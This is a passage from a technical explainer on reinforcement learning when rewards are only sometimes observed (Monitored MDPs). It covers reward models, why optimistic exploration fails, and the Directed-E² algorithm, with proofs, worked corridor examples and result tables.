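When it sees ⊥, it leaves both unchanged. Either way, it then updates the Q-function with the average instead of the observed reward:

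Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [R̂(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ) + rᵐₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)]

In the Simple grid, the agent only has to ask for the reward once while entering the goal. It sees a reward of 1 and stores it. The next time it makes the same move without asking, it sees ⊥ but updates the Q-function with the stored 1. Entering the goal is then worth 1 without a request and 0.8 with one, so the agent learns to stop asking.

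This version learned an optimal policy in all three grids. It avoids penalty cells when monitoring is off because R̂ doesn't depend on the monitor. It also switches monitoring off in the Button grid because its single Q-function includes the fees. But if the agent has never seen the reward for a state and action, R̂ has only an arbitrary starting value there, so the method is no better than replacing ⊥ with a constant.

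### How much do hidden rewards slow learning?

Parisi and colleagues compare these methods with an "Oracle", which is Q-learning that always sees the environment reward but still incurs the monitor's fees. They also add three harder monitors in the same kind of grid:

- **N-Monitor** is the N-Supporters monitor with five people.
- **Limited-Time** starts each episode with monitoring on. At every step there is a 20% chance that monitoring ends for the rest of the episode.
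- **Limited-Use** runs on a battery that lasts seven steps, and the agent earns an extra 1 if the battery is empty when it reaches the goal.

The table shows the average number of steps to reach an optimal policy, counting only successful runs. If some runs failed, a percentage shows the share that succeeded. In the last two columns, the environment reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and training lasts 100,000 steps.

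| Task | Oracle | Reward model | Sequential | Joint | Oracle, noisy | Reward model, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 134 | 130 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 533 | 535 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | never | never | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| N-Monitor | 1,568 | 2,146 | 1,639 | never | 23,087 | 56,346 (97%) |
| Limited-Time | 1,911 | 2,109 (97%) | 2,728 (72%) | 2,755 (73%) | 26,977 | 58,790 (99%) |
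| Limited-Use | 2,157 | 2,252 | never | 2,940 (99%) | 20,197 | 47,342 (97%) |

Without noise, the reward model needs between 4% and 65% more steps than the Oracle. One observation is enough to learn a reward that never varies, so hiding rewards does little harm once the agent has seen each of them. The reward model is the only one of the five methods that solves all six tasks, though Sequential is clearly faster on N-Monitor.

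With noise, it needs 1.6 to 2.4 times as many steps as the Oracle. Noise of 0.05 matters even though the goal is worth 1, because the agent can repeat an action forever. If R̂ is 0.01 too high for walking into a wall, doing so forever appears to be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the goal. An average of 25 observations typically still has an error of about 0.01, so the agent needs many observations of each reward, and these take longer to collect when rewards are sometimes hidden.

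Sequential and Joint never reached an optimal policy in the noisy tasks. Comparing them with the reward model is unfair, because the experiments use a learning rate of 1. Each update then replaces the old entry, so Qᵉ depends on the latest noisy reward, while R̂ averages all the observed rewards. The Oracle also uses R̂, so comparing it with the reward model is fair. With a learning rate that falls over time, Sequential would average out the noise too, and its guarantee for invariant tasks assumes such a rate.

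### When does the reward model find an optimal policy?

Parisi and colleagues give three conditions:

1. **Reachability.** The agent can get from any joint state to any other.
2. **Observability.** With unlimited exploration, the agent will see the environment reward for every environment state and action.
3. **Truthfulness.** The monitor shows the true environment reward or ⊥.

The second condition only requires the agent to see each reward under at least one monitor state and action. Proposition 1 in their paper states that Q-learning with a reward model converges to an optimal policy in every Mon-MDP that meets these conditions and has finitely many states and actions. The proof also assumes that exploration fades so that the policy becomes greedy in the limit, but slowly enough that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, it assumes that the learning rates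 add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The proof has four steps:

1. The agent visits every joint state infinitely often, so it sees the true reward for every environment state and action infinitely often.
2. Each average R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) therefore converges to the true expected reward. (The paper cites the central limit theorem here, but the result it needs is the law of large numbers.)
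3. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so replacing each random reward with its expected value doesn't change the Q-function.
4. In the limit, the update is therefore the same as ordinary Q-learning with visible rewards, which converges to an optimal policy under these assumptions.

The second step assumes without justification that the rewards the agent sees are a fair sample of all rewards. The Semi-Random monitor meets all three conditions and still biases the average.

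A better algorithm can't always correct this bias. For example, a task might have one state and two actions, a safe one that always earns 0.5 and a risky one that earns 1 or 0. In one version of the task, the risky action earns 1 with probability 0.6, and the monitor shows every 0 but only half of the 1s. In the other, it earns 1 with probability 3/7, and the monitor shows each reward with probability 0.7, whatever its value. In both versions, the agent sees a 1 on 30% of tries, a 0 on 40% and ⊥ on 30%. If both monitors also show the safe reward 70% of the time, the agent can't tell the two versions apart from what it sees. Yet the risky action earns 0.6 on average in the first version and about 0.43 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first.

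So Proposition 1 is false as stated. The proof works if a fourth condition is added, that the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on how high it turns out to be. This condition is unnecessary if the reward for each state and action never varies. All six test tasks meet the fourth condition, so the error doesn't affect the experiments.

### What goes wrong without each condition?

**Without reachability**, the agent may run out of chances to learn. Suppose a supervisor leaves for good after the agent has seen ten rewards from an action that earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. There is a 17% chance that fewer than half of those rewards were 1s. The agent would then rank this action below one that always earns 0.5, and it would see no more rewards that could correct the mistake. Ordinary Q-learning has a similar problem if a robot can trap itself in one place. Monitoring that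 ends partway through an episode is less serious, because in Limited-Time it resumes at the start of the next one.

Without observability, at least one entry in the reward model may keep its starting value forever. If the monitor never shows the reward for entering a certain cell, the agent cannot distinguish a task where that reward is 1 from one where it is −1. What the agent should do then is a separate problem. Mohammedalamen and Bowling regard the need to see every reward as a serious restriction on the reward model, in addition to its need for finite tables.

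If the monitor isn't truthful, the reward model converges to the average of what the monitor shows, which may be wrong. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a monitor that clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. In the task with states A, B and C, clipping turns 2 into 1 and −10 into −1. A round trip between A and B then appears to earn 0, the same as one between B and C, when it actually earns −8. Asking for monitoring more often doesn't help, since the monitor clips the reward every time.

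An untruthful monitor doesn't always do damage. In the Penalty grid, clipping would change −10 to −1, but crossing a penalty cell would still cancel the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent would still take the safe route. A monitor that adds random errors with an average of 0 is also untruthful by definition, but the errors average out in R̂. Parisi and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient but possibly not necessary, and cite reward shaping, in which a designer changes the rewards to speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal.

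### A guarantee only in the limit

Proposition 1 doesn't specify how many steps the agent needs. The earlier Mon-MDP algorithms have only asymptotic guarantees, which apply as the number of steps goes to infinity, and Kazemipour and colleagues list this as a weakness.

The exploration it assumes would also be harmful outside a simulation, because the agent has to keep trying every action in every joint state, including actions that earn −10. The household robot would have to keep spilling water, and the owner would have to be watching often enough for the robot to learn from it.

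The experiments don't follow the proof's assumptions either. The learning rate stays at 1, and the probability of a random action falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a fixed training period. The results therefore show that the method works in small grids with short training, but they don't test the guarantee.

These grids are also small enough for random exploration to work. The Simple grid has 72 joint state-action pairs, so 10,000 steps allow about 139 visits to each on average. N-Monitor has 900 pairs, and only one of its five monitor actions shows the reward at each step. A random choice therefore reveals the reward a fifth of the time, whether the agent has seen that reward often or never. In Limited-Time, random moves also use up the few steps on which monitoring is on. Parisi and colleagues suggest using those steps to try actions whose rewards the agent has not yet seen, which ε-greedy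 exploration does not prioritize.

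## Why does optimistic exploration fail when rewards are hidden?

Optimism is a standard way to make an agent try unfamiliar actions. The agent gives each action a high estimated value until it has evidence, and always picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent sees every reward, this works because either the action is as good as estimated, or the reward lowers the estimate and the agent tries something else. When the reward is hidden, the estimate may never come down, and the agent can repeat a bad action forever.

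### A corridor with two coins

Suppose a corridor has six cells and the agent starts in cell 2. Cell 1 holds a coin worth 0.1, and cell 6 holds a coin worth 1. Collecting either coin ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. The agent knows the layout and that empty cells earn 0. It doesn't know what the coins are worth, so it optimistically values both at 1.

If the agent sees every reward, it recovers after one episode. The left coin is one move away and looks worth 1. The right coin is four moves away and looks worth 0.99³, or about 0.970. So the agent goes left, sees a reward of 0.1 and lowers its estimate. In the next episode it goes right, sees a reward of 1, and goes right from then on. Its total loss is 0.870, the difference between the 0.970 it would have earned by going right in the first episode and the 0.1 it got.

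Now suppose the agent sees a coin's reward only if it asks on the step when it collects the coin. The agent knows that asking carries a penalty of 0.2.

| Option | Looks worth | Is worth |
|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0.1 |
| left, asking | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| right | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| right, asking | 0.776 | 0.776 |

The agent goes left without asking and sees ⊥. It still values the coin at 1, so it makes the same choice in every later episode. Over 1,000 episodes it earns 100 instead of 970.

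A single request at the left coin would fix this, because the agent would see the reward of 0.1 and go right from then on, without needing to ask about the right coin. A request at the right coin would not help, because it would only confirm the estimate of 1, and the agent would go back to the closer coin.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling use a similar corridor in which the agent has to press a costly button before it can see what the coins are worth. The problem doesn't depend on the size of the cost. Asking changes neither the environment reward nor the next state, so for any move

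Q(move, ask) = Q(move, don't ask) − 0.2

Raising the estimate of the coin's reward raises the value of collecting it equally, whether or not the agent queries. Schulze and Evans argue more generally that an optimal agent in a known MDP never queries, and that an optimistic agent never queries either because it acts as if its optimistic model were known.

### Visible rewards elsewhere don't help

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling explain that informative rewards along the way can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent sees a penalty each time it enters an empty cell, equal to 0.01 times the distance to the right coin. As the agent moves right, the penalties shrink from 0.03 to 0.02 to 0.01, which suggests that it is heading in the correct direction. But they also lower the apparent value of going right from 0.970 to 0.911, while going left still looks worth 1 because none of the rewards the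 agent has seen show what the left coin is worth. The agent then prefers the left coin even more strongly, because collecting it ends the episode before any penalties.

### Optimistic initial values

The simplest optimistic agent starts every entry in its Q-table at a high value. If it skips the update when the reward is ⊥, the unmonitored entries stay high, as in the 3×3 grids, so in the corridor the agent goes left forever.

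A reward model can cause the opposite problem. In most of their tasks, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling start the optimistic agent's Q-values at 1 but its reward estimates between −0.1 and 0.1. If the agent collects a coin and sees ⊥, the Q-value for that move drops from 1 to about 0 without any evidence. Suppose a monitor hides each coin's reward half the time. If the agent doesn't see the reward on its first visit to the right-hand coin, it rates that coin at about 0. Once it has seen 0.1 from the left-hand coin, it has no reason to go back to the right-hand one.

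With Ask, this agent does make some requests, because the entries for asking also start at 1, but it may then keep paying for them. Suppose it uses a learning rate of 1 and collects the right coin first without asking and later with asking. Its table then contains about 0 for not asking and 0.8 for asking. The reward model now has the correct value of 1, but the entry for not asking stays too low until the agent repeats the move without asking. The agent chooses the action with the higher entry, so it pays the fee in every episode.

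### Count-based bonuses

Other algorithms add a bonus that shrinks with experience. Kazemipour and colleagues build on one called MBIE-EB. It estimates the rewards and transitions, adds β/√N(s, a) to each estimated reward, and acts optimally in the resulting model. N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β scales the bonus.

In an ordinary MDP, every visit reveals a reward, so counting visits is the same as counting observed rewards. In a Mon-MDP, the choice matters:

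- **Counting visits** makes the agent too confident. With β = 1, the bonus falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits, even if the agent has never seen the reward.
- **Counting observed rewards** keeps the bonus high for as long as the agent is ignorant. But the bonus is the same with or without a request, so it draws the agent to the coin without giving it a reason to ask.

Kazemipour and colleagues first consider a version with three bonuses. The bonus for the environment reward depends on how often the agent has observed that reward. The bonus for the monitor reward depends on how often the agent has used each monitor action, and the bonus for the transitions depends on how often it has visited each joint state-action pair. They point out that if an environment reward can never be observed, its bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps looking for it forever. For solvable Mon-MDPs, however, they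 say MBIE-EB's theoretical guarantees "apply directly".

That doesn't seem right. In the corridor, the bonus for the environment reward cancels out when the agent compares asking with not asking. If the agent knows the fee, the difference in value is

−0.2 + β/√N(left, ask) − β/√N(left, don't ask)

The agent asks only while this is positive. With β = 1, it makes at most about 25 requests at the left coin, however often it goes there. If the monitor always answers, the first request is enough. If the monitor answers with probability 0.05, there is a 28% chance that all 25 requests fail, in which case the agent goes left forever without asking again.

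A larger β leads to more requests, so a suitable β might restore the guarantee. But that β would have to depend on the fee and the observation probability, which don't appear in the theory for ordinary MDPs. The problem affects only this preliminary version. The final algorithm combines optimism with pessimism and has a separate procedure for finding hidden rewards.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods use a similar bonus. The version that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling test adds √(2 log n / N(s, a)) to the Q-value, where n is the total number of visits to the state. An action the agent has never tried has an infinite bonus, so in the corridor this agent soon asks about the left coin and recovers. The bonus is less useful with the Button monitor because it only affects the choice between actions in the current joint state. Actions the agent hasn't tried with monitoring on therefore give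 it no reason to walk to the button. In one run of 40,000 steps on River Swim, the agents with such bonuses never visited most state-action pairs with monitoring on.

### Optimistic models

R-MAX and UCRL plan for the model with the highest return among the reward and transition models that are plausible given the data. In the corridor, both coins are worth 1 in that model. Going left without asking is then optimal, so these algorithms have the same flaw.

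Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling conclude that optimistic algorithms would never press the button. This is too strong unless the agent already knows the penalty for pressing it. An agent that doesn't know the penalty can be optimistic about the monitor reward too, and will press the button to find out. It may see some environment rewards as a result, but once it knows the penalty it has no reason to keep pressing, even if it still doesn't know what the coins are worth.

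### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, starts with a probability distribution over possible tasks. The agent draws one task at random, acts optimally for it, and updates the distribution with what it observes. It can therefore act on a low estimate as well as a high one. But it never asks, because in every task it might draw, asking lowers its reward by 0.2 and gains nothing.

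For example, suppose the agent thinks each coin is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, independently of the other. It goes right only if it draws 0.1 for the left coin and 1 for the right one, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average reward is about 0.32 per episode, compared with 0.1 for the optimistic agent. This average never improves, because the agent never sees anything that would change its probabilities.

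*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) gives a simpler example, a spam filter that can classify an email or pay a small cost c for the true label. A wrong classification costs 1, and the filter gets no feedback unless it pays. Suppose either all the emails are spam or none are, with equal probability. Paying is not optimal in either case, so posterior sampling never pays. It guesses at random forever and loses 500 on average over 1,000 emails, even though a single label would show whether the emails are all spam.

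### Intrinsic rewards

An intrinsic reward is an extra reward the agent gives itself for exploring, such as for visiting a rarely visited state. Unlike a UCB bonus, it enters the Q-function, so it can encourage the agent to travel to distant states. But a reward for visits doesn't depend on whether the visit reveals the environment reward.

The size of the intrinsic reward also matters. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling use 0.01/√N(s, a), which is at most 0.01 and can't offset a penalty of 0.2 for a request. With 1/√N(s, a), the intrinsic reward would outweigh the penalty until the agent had made about 25 requests, the same limit as with MBIE-EB. A much larger intrinsic reward can distract the agent from the task. If the agent received the intrinsic reward only when it saw an environment reward, it would at least have a reason to ask.

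### Random actions soften the problem

In the corridor, ε-greedy exploration would soon solve the optimistic agent's problem. The starting cell has four joint actions, so with ε = 0.1 the agent goes left and asks by chance in 1 of every 40 episodes. The coin's value is fixed, so one answer is enough to learn it.

This becomes much slower if the monitor rarely reveals the reward or the agent needs several unlikely actions in a row. If the monitor reveals the reward with probability 0.05, the average wait rises from 40 episodes to 800. If the agent must take three specific actions in a row, each against its current policy, the chance of taking all three is 1 in 64,000.

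To behave optimally in the end, the agent must also stop acting at random. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling reduce ε from 1 to 0 during training. If the agent hasn't seen the important rewards before ε reaches 0, it keeps its mistaken policy. In their tests, random actions helped, but the agents that relied on them still learned suboptimal policies in most runs.

### The argument in partial monitoring

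Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling trace the case against optimism to work on partial monitoring. They cite *The End of Optimism?*, in which Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling can achieve the best possible long-run regret in certain bandits. The agent sees its rewards in these bandits, but an action it knows to be bad can still be the best source of information.

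In the standard example, three arms have average rewards that depend on two unknown numbers, x and y:

- Arm A pays x.
- Arm B pays y.
- Arm C pays (1 − ε)x + 2εy, where ε is a small number unrelated to ε-greedy exploration.

The true values are x = 1 and y = 0, so A is best, C is slightly worse and B is much worse. Once the agent knows that x is 1, it only needs to check that y is below 0.5, because otherwise C would be at least as good as A.

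Playing B measures y directly. If the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, telling y = 0 from y = 0.5 takes on the order of 4 plays, each of which loses 1. With ε = 0.01, the same difference in y changes C's reward by only 0.01, so detecting it by playing C takes on the order of 10,000 plays. Each loses 0.01, for a total of 100. An optimistic agent stops playing B once it is confident that y is below 1. Values between 0.5 and 1 are still possible, so it continues the test with C and loses much more reward.

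The optimistic agent eventually learns which arm is best because it can see the rewards, although its regret grows without limit as ε shrinks. In the corridor, the agent never learns the best policy.

### Choosing actions for their information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed choosing actions by weighing their cost against what they reveal. At each step, the agent minimises

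(expected regret)² / information gain

The information gain is how much the next observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about which action is best. An action that is expected to lose some reward and provides no information has an infinite ratio, so an informative action can be the better choice even if it is expected to lose more reward.

In the corridor, one can treat each episode as a single choice among the four options. If each coin is again equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, the results are as follows, with information measured in bits:

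| Option | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.218 | 0 | infinite |
| left, asking | 0.418 | 0.311 | 0.560 |
| right | 0.234 | 0 | infinite |
| right, asking | 0.428 | 0.311 | 0.588 |

The agent goes left and asks. The method also allows random mixtures of options, but none has a lower ratio here. When the agent sees 0.1, it switches to going right and asks about the right coin less than 1% of the time. The answer hardly matters by then, because going left would gain just 0.003 even if the right coin is also worth only 0.1.

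The method also does well where optimism is inefficient. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulates the three-arm example and finds that a new family of algorithms does much better than both optimism and Thompson sampling. One of the new algorithms performs about as well as information-directed sampling.

### The computational price

Four options are easy to compare, but larger problems require much more calculation. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) describes a procedure in which the agent uses everything it has observed to calculate the expected regret and information gain of every action in every round, then finds the best mixture of actions. In a task with states, the agent must choose between policies instead. The Simple grid has nine cells and eight joint actions, so there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, ways to assign one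 action to each cell. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling note that updating the agent's beliefs can also be intractable, even for small problems.

Looking only one query ahead takes less computation, but Krueger and colleagues explain that it makes the agent stop querying too early. When rewards are noisy, one more observation usually doesn't change which action looks best, so it appears to have little or no value, even if 20 more would change the decision. Their agent instead estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change its choice of action, and queries only if their total cost is low compared with the expected loss from never querying again. In their bandit experiments, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance was more robust to changes in the query cost.

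Planning further ahead can also fail. When Schulze and Evans applied an existing tree-search planner to queries that carry a penalty, the planner queried far too rarely. In its simulations, the agent didn't use the answers to its queries, so querying looked worthless. They improved the results by letting the simulated agent learn during each simulation, but this made the simulations slower.

Partial monitoring has more efficient methods for problems without states. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) gives an algorithm whose worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. This holds for a class of games that includes the spam filter when c is below 1/2. For a million emails, the regret bound is about 38,000, compared with an average of 500,000 for guessing at random. But *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision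 Making* (2023) explains that the learner in partial monitoring is told how feedback relates to rewards. An agent in a Mon-MDP usually has to discover how the monitor works, and may have to travel to a state where it can ask for feedback.

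## How can an agent explore without relying on rewards?

In the corridor, an optimistic agent never gives up reward to see what the left coin is worth, because its reward estimates decide where it explores. Directed Exploration-Exploitation, or Directed-E², chooses where to explore without using those estimates. The agent explores by travelling to the joint state-action pair it has tried least often, however much reward it loses getting there and whether or not it will see a reward when it arrives. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling presented the algorithm at NeurIPS in 2024. Kazemipour and colleagues describe it as the best-performing algorithm for Mon-MDPs until their own model-based method overtook it in 2025.

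### The rule at each step

The agent keeps a count N(s, a) of how often it has taken each joint action in each joint state. At every step t, it does the following:

1. It finds the pair with the lowest count and makes that pair its goal. If several pairs tie, it takes the first one in a fixed order.
2. It divides log t by the goal's count.
3. If the ratio is above a threshold, it takes a step towards the goal.
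4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the agent is at step 100, where the natural logarithm is about 4.6. If the agent has tried some pair only 4 times, the ratio is 1.15 and the agent heads for that pair. If it has tried every pair at least 5 times, the ratio is at most 0.92 and it acts greedily. An untried pair has a count of 0 and an infinite ratio, so the agent must visit every pair at least once before it acts greedily.

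The logarithm keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so the agent never stops exploring but does so less and less often. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the agent has tried a pair 10 times, and the greedy policy never uses that pair, the agent returns to it at about steps 22,000, 60,000 and 163,000. The designer doesn't have to choose how fast exploration declines, as with ε in ε-greedy exploration, because the ratio falls by itself as the counts rise.

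Breaking ties in the fixed order keeps the agent's goal the same until the agent reaches it. If the agent broke ties at random at every step, it could set off for one untried pair, switch to another halfway and reach neither.

In the corridor, the agent makes decisions in four cells. Each offers two moves and a choice between asking and not asking, so there are 16 state-action pairs. Suppose the fixed order begins with the starting cell. In the first episode, the agent goes left without asking and sees ⊥. That pair now has a count of 1, while going left and asking has a count of 0, so the agent does that in the second episode. It loses 0.2 for asking and sees the reward of 0.1. Its high initial estimate for the left coin does not affect this choice. Later, it asks at the right coin because it has not tried that yet, and sees the reward of 1.

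### Finding the way to a goal

The agent also needs a goal policy, which selects actions that lead to the chosen pair. Choosing actions at random would also get it there, but slowly. In a row of 20 cells with five actions, of which only left and right move the agent, a random walk from one end to the other takes 950 steps on average, compared with 19 for a direct walk.

Directed-E² learns direct routes with successor functions. For a goal pair g, the successor function is the expected discounted number of times the agent will visit g:

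S_g(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σₖ₌ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · 1{(sₖ, aₖ) = g} ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in the goal state and takes the goal action, and 0 otherwise. The definition adapts the successor representation, introduced in 1993, which predicts visits to states under one given policy. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling instead predict visits to state-action pairs and give each pair its own policy, the one that maximises S_g.

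The agent learns each successor function with Q-learning, using the indicator in place of the reward:

S_g(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) S_g(sₜ, aₜ) + α [1{(sₜ, aₜ) = g} + γ maxₐ S_g(sₜ₊₁, a)]

This update never encounters ⊥ because the agent observes its joint state and chooses its joint action, so it always knows whether it has just visited g. A single step can update the successor functions of all goals, including those the agent was not heading for, because Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another.

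Suppose the goal in the corridor is to move right from cell 5 while asking, which collects the right coin. If the count covers only the current episode, the goal pair has a value of 1, because the episode ends there. Moving right from cell 4 has an indicator of 0 and leads to a cell whose best value is 1, so its value is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. From cell 3 the value is about 0.98, and from cell 2 about 0.97. Moving left from cell 2 ends the episode at the other coin, so its value is 0. The agent reaches its goal by moving towards higher values.

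This calculation does not include the fee. Asking on the way to the goal doesn't slow the agent down, so moving right has the same successor value with or without a request. The agent breaks such ties at random and therefore asks on about half of its steps, even where it already knows the reward. Because it ignores the fee, the agent learns what an optimistic agent misses, but it also incurs many fees during training.

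At the start, the successor functions are wrong too. While travelling, the agent therefore acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value of S_g. In the experiments, ε falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training.

### Is the learned route the fastest one?

An earlier draft of the paper, *Beyond Optimism* (2024), calls the policy that maximises S_g the optimal goal policy, while the later version calls it "a suitable alternative". The correction matters only in tasks with randomness. If T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, maximising S_g means maximising the average of γᵀ, which is not the same as minimising the average of T.

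For example, suppose one route always takes 50 steps, and another takes 1 step half the time and 110 steps otherwise. The second route is slower on average, at 55.5 steps. But with γ = 0.99, the average of γᵀ is about 0.66 for the second route and 0.61 for the first, so the agent takes the second. Discounting makes each extra step of delay matter less than the one before, which favours routes with uncertain lengths. Without randomness, minimising the average number of steps and maximising the average of γᵀ always pick the same route.

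### The guarantee

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave the standard description of exploration that fades at the right speed. A policy is greedy in the limit with infinite exploration, or GLIE, if it meets two conditions:

- The agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
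- In the limit, the policy is greedy with respect to the Q-function with probability 1.

Murphy gives ε-greedy exploration, with ε gradually falling to 0, as an example of a strategy that is greedy in the limit with infinite exploration (GLIE). Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling state in Theorem 1 of their paper that Directed-E² is also GLIE if its goal policy can reach every state-action pair in a bounded time.

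The paper measures this time with the goal-relative diameter, which for a goal g is the expected number of steps the goal policy takes to reach g from the worst starting state. D is an upper bound on this number for all goals. Such a bound can exist only if the agent can get from any state to any other, and if it can, even a random goal policy has one.

The proof counts how much time the agent spends exploring:

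1. **Trips end at the goal.** Once the agent sets off for g, it keeps going until it gets there. No other pair can overtake g as the goal, because counts never fall. The ratio can't drop below the threshold either, because log t rises while N(g) stays the same.
2. **Trips are rare.** The agent starts a trip to g only if log t / N(g) is above the threshold, which means that N(g) is below log t / threshold. Every earlier trip added at least 1 to N(g). By step t, the agent has therefore started fewer than log t / threshold + 1 trips to g.
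3. **Trips are short.** Each one takes at most D steps on average. Multiplying by the number of pairs, |S||A|, and dividing by t gives a bound on the expected share of time spent exploring:

   share < |S||A| · D · (log t / threshold + 1) / t

4. **The share vanishes.** The denominator t grows faster than log t, so the bound goes to 0. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, then shows that the actual share is also very likely to be small.
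5. **The agent still visits everything.** It acts greedily only when every count is at least log t / threshold. It keeps returning to greedy actions as t grows, so every count must grow without limit.

With 100 pairs, D = 20 and a threshold of 1, the bound on the share is about 0.25 after 100,000 steps and 0.03 after a million. After 10,000 steps it is about 2, which is uninformative because a share can't be above 1.

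If the conditions for learning with a reward model also hold, the Q-function converges to the optimal one, and the agent spends a growing share of its time following an optimal policy.

The proof shows that the share of time spent exploring goes to zero, which is slightly weaker than GLIE's second condition, that the policy itself becomes greedy. In a task without randomness, the agent starts its rare exploratory trips at predictable steps, and at those steps it explores with probability 1, however late they come. Q-learning still converges, because it needs only the infinite visits. The difference could matter for a method such as SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent is following.

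### What the theorem does not give

The theorem limits the time the agent spends exploring, but not the number of steps it needs to find a near-optimal policy. An agent can spend little time exploring and still have a poor estimate of what it should do.

The bound doesn't account for the probability of observing a reward or the penalty for requesting one. With a threshold of 1, the theory guarantees only about 14 visits to each state-action pair by the time the agent acts greedily at step one million. If the agent can see a certain reward only by requesting it, and the monitor reveals it with probability 0.05, there is a 49% chance that all 14 requests fail and the reward model still contains its arbitrary starting value.

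A lower threshold leads to more visits but delays greedy behaviour. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent needs to have visited each pair about 1,380 times by step one million, which makes a complete failure extremely unlikely. But with this threshold, the bound on the share of exploration in the example with 100 pairs stays above 1 until about 3 million steps.

The bound also applies to a random goal policy, which has a much larger D. The claim that successor functions are a good way to reach goals therefore depends on the experiments, not the theorem.

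### Tests on 48 tasks

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling combined eight environments with six monitors. In every environment except River Swim, the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. Staying on a coin collects it and ends the episode. A large coin is worth 1, and small coins worth 0.1 are distractions.

| Environment | Cells | Main difficulty | Training steps with all rewards visible |
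|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 36 | the large coin is in the far corner | 5,000 |
| Loop | 9 | one-way cells force a detour | 5,000 |
| Hazard | 16 | some cells give −10, and in quicksand 90% of actions fail | 10,000 |
| One-Way | 12 | the only path to the large coin crosses small penalties | 10,000 |
| Corridor | 20 | the large coin is at the far end | 30,000 |
| Two-Room (2×11) | 22 | one-way cells divide the small coin from the large one | 5,000 |
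| Two-Room (3×5) | 15 | a one-way cell and quicksand | 10,000 |
| River Swim | 6 | the current pushes the agent back | 20,000 |

The monitors are Full, Semi-Random, Ask, Button, N-Supporters with four people, and Level-Up. Agents train for longer with harder monitors. The number of training steps is multiplied by 3 for Ask, 2 for Button, 10 for N-Supporters and 20 for Level-Up, so training in the Corridor with Level-Up lasts 600,000 steps.

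The experiments compare Directed-E² with five other ways to explore. Four are optimistic initial values, ε-greedy exploration, a UCB bonus and an intrinsic reward for rare visits. The fifth, Q-Counts, learns a separate function that adds up the discounted visit counts the agent will encounter after an action. This function replaces the ordinary count in the UCB bonus, so the agent favours actions that lead to rarely visited areas, even ones several steps away.

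All six methods use Q-learning with a reward model and γ = 0.99. The researchers ran each method 100 times per task with different random seeds, and measured the return of the current greedy policy at 1,000 points during training.

Directed-E² starts its Q-values at −10, while the other methods start at 1, or 50 in River Swim. This difference doesn't seem to explain the results, because when Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tried −10 with the four methods that use random actions, those methods did significantly worse, often settling for the small coins.

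### Results

The paper reports that Directed-E² was the only method that found an optimal policy "in the vast majority of the seeds" for all environments and monitors. The exact share of successful runs is unknown because the paper gives no percentage and its main results are curves of average return. According to the appendix, Directed-E² didn't significantly outperform the other methods in River Swim, although it did no worse than any of them under any monitor.

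Optimistic initial values worked best when all rewards were visible and the environment had no randomness, because the agent then wastes no time on pairs it can already rule out. Optimism failed in River Swim even with all rewards visible. In the other environments, even the Semi-Random monitor made the optimistic agent settle on worse policies. The other four methods also learned relatively quickly with visible rewards, but had particular trouble with the harder monitors.

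Directed-E² also saw many more rewards in the tasks where the agent must act to see them. It saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps (half) in Empty with Ask, and about 12,500 in 50,000 (a quarter) with N-Supporters. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling take these shares as a hint that the agent explores uniformly. This is weak evidence, because an agent that chose every action at random would also ask half the time and call the right one of four people a quarter of the time. The shares show that the agent doesn't avoid the penalty for seeing rewards, but they don't show whether it covers the grid evenly.

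The visit counts in the River Swim run with the Button monitor are better evidence. Agents with exploration bonuses missed most of the joint pairs with monitoring on, while Directed-E² visited every joint pair between 374 and 3,425 times. The task has 24 such pairs, so an even spread over 40,000 steps would give each about 1,667 visits. Some unevenness is hard to avoid because the agent starts near the left end and the current pushes it further left.

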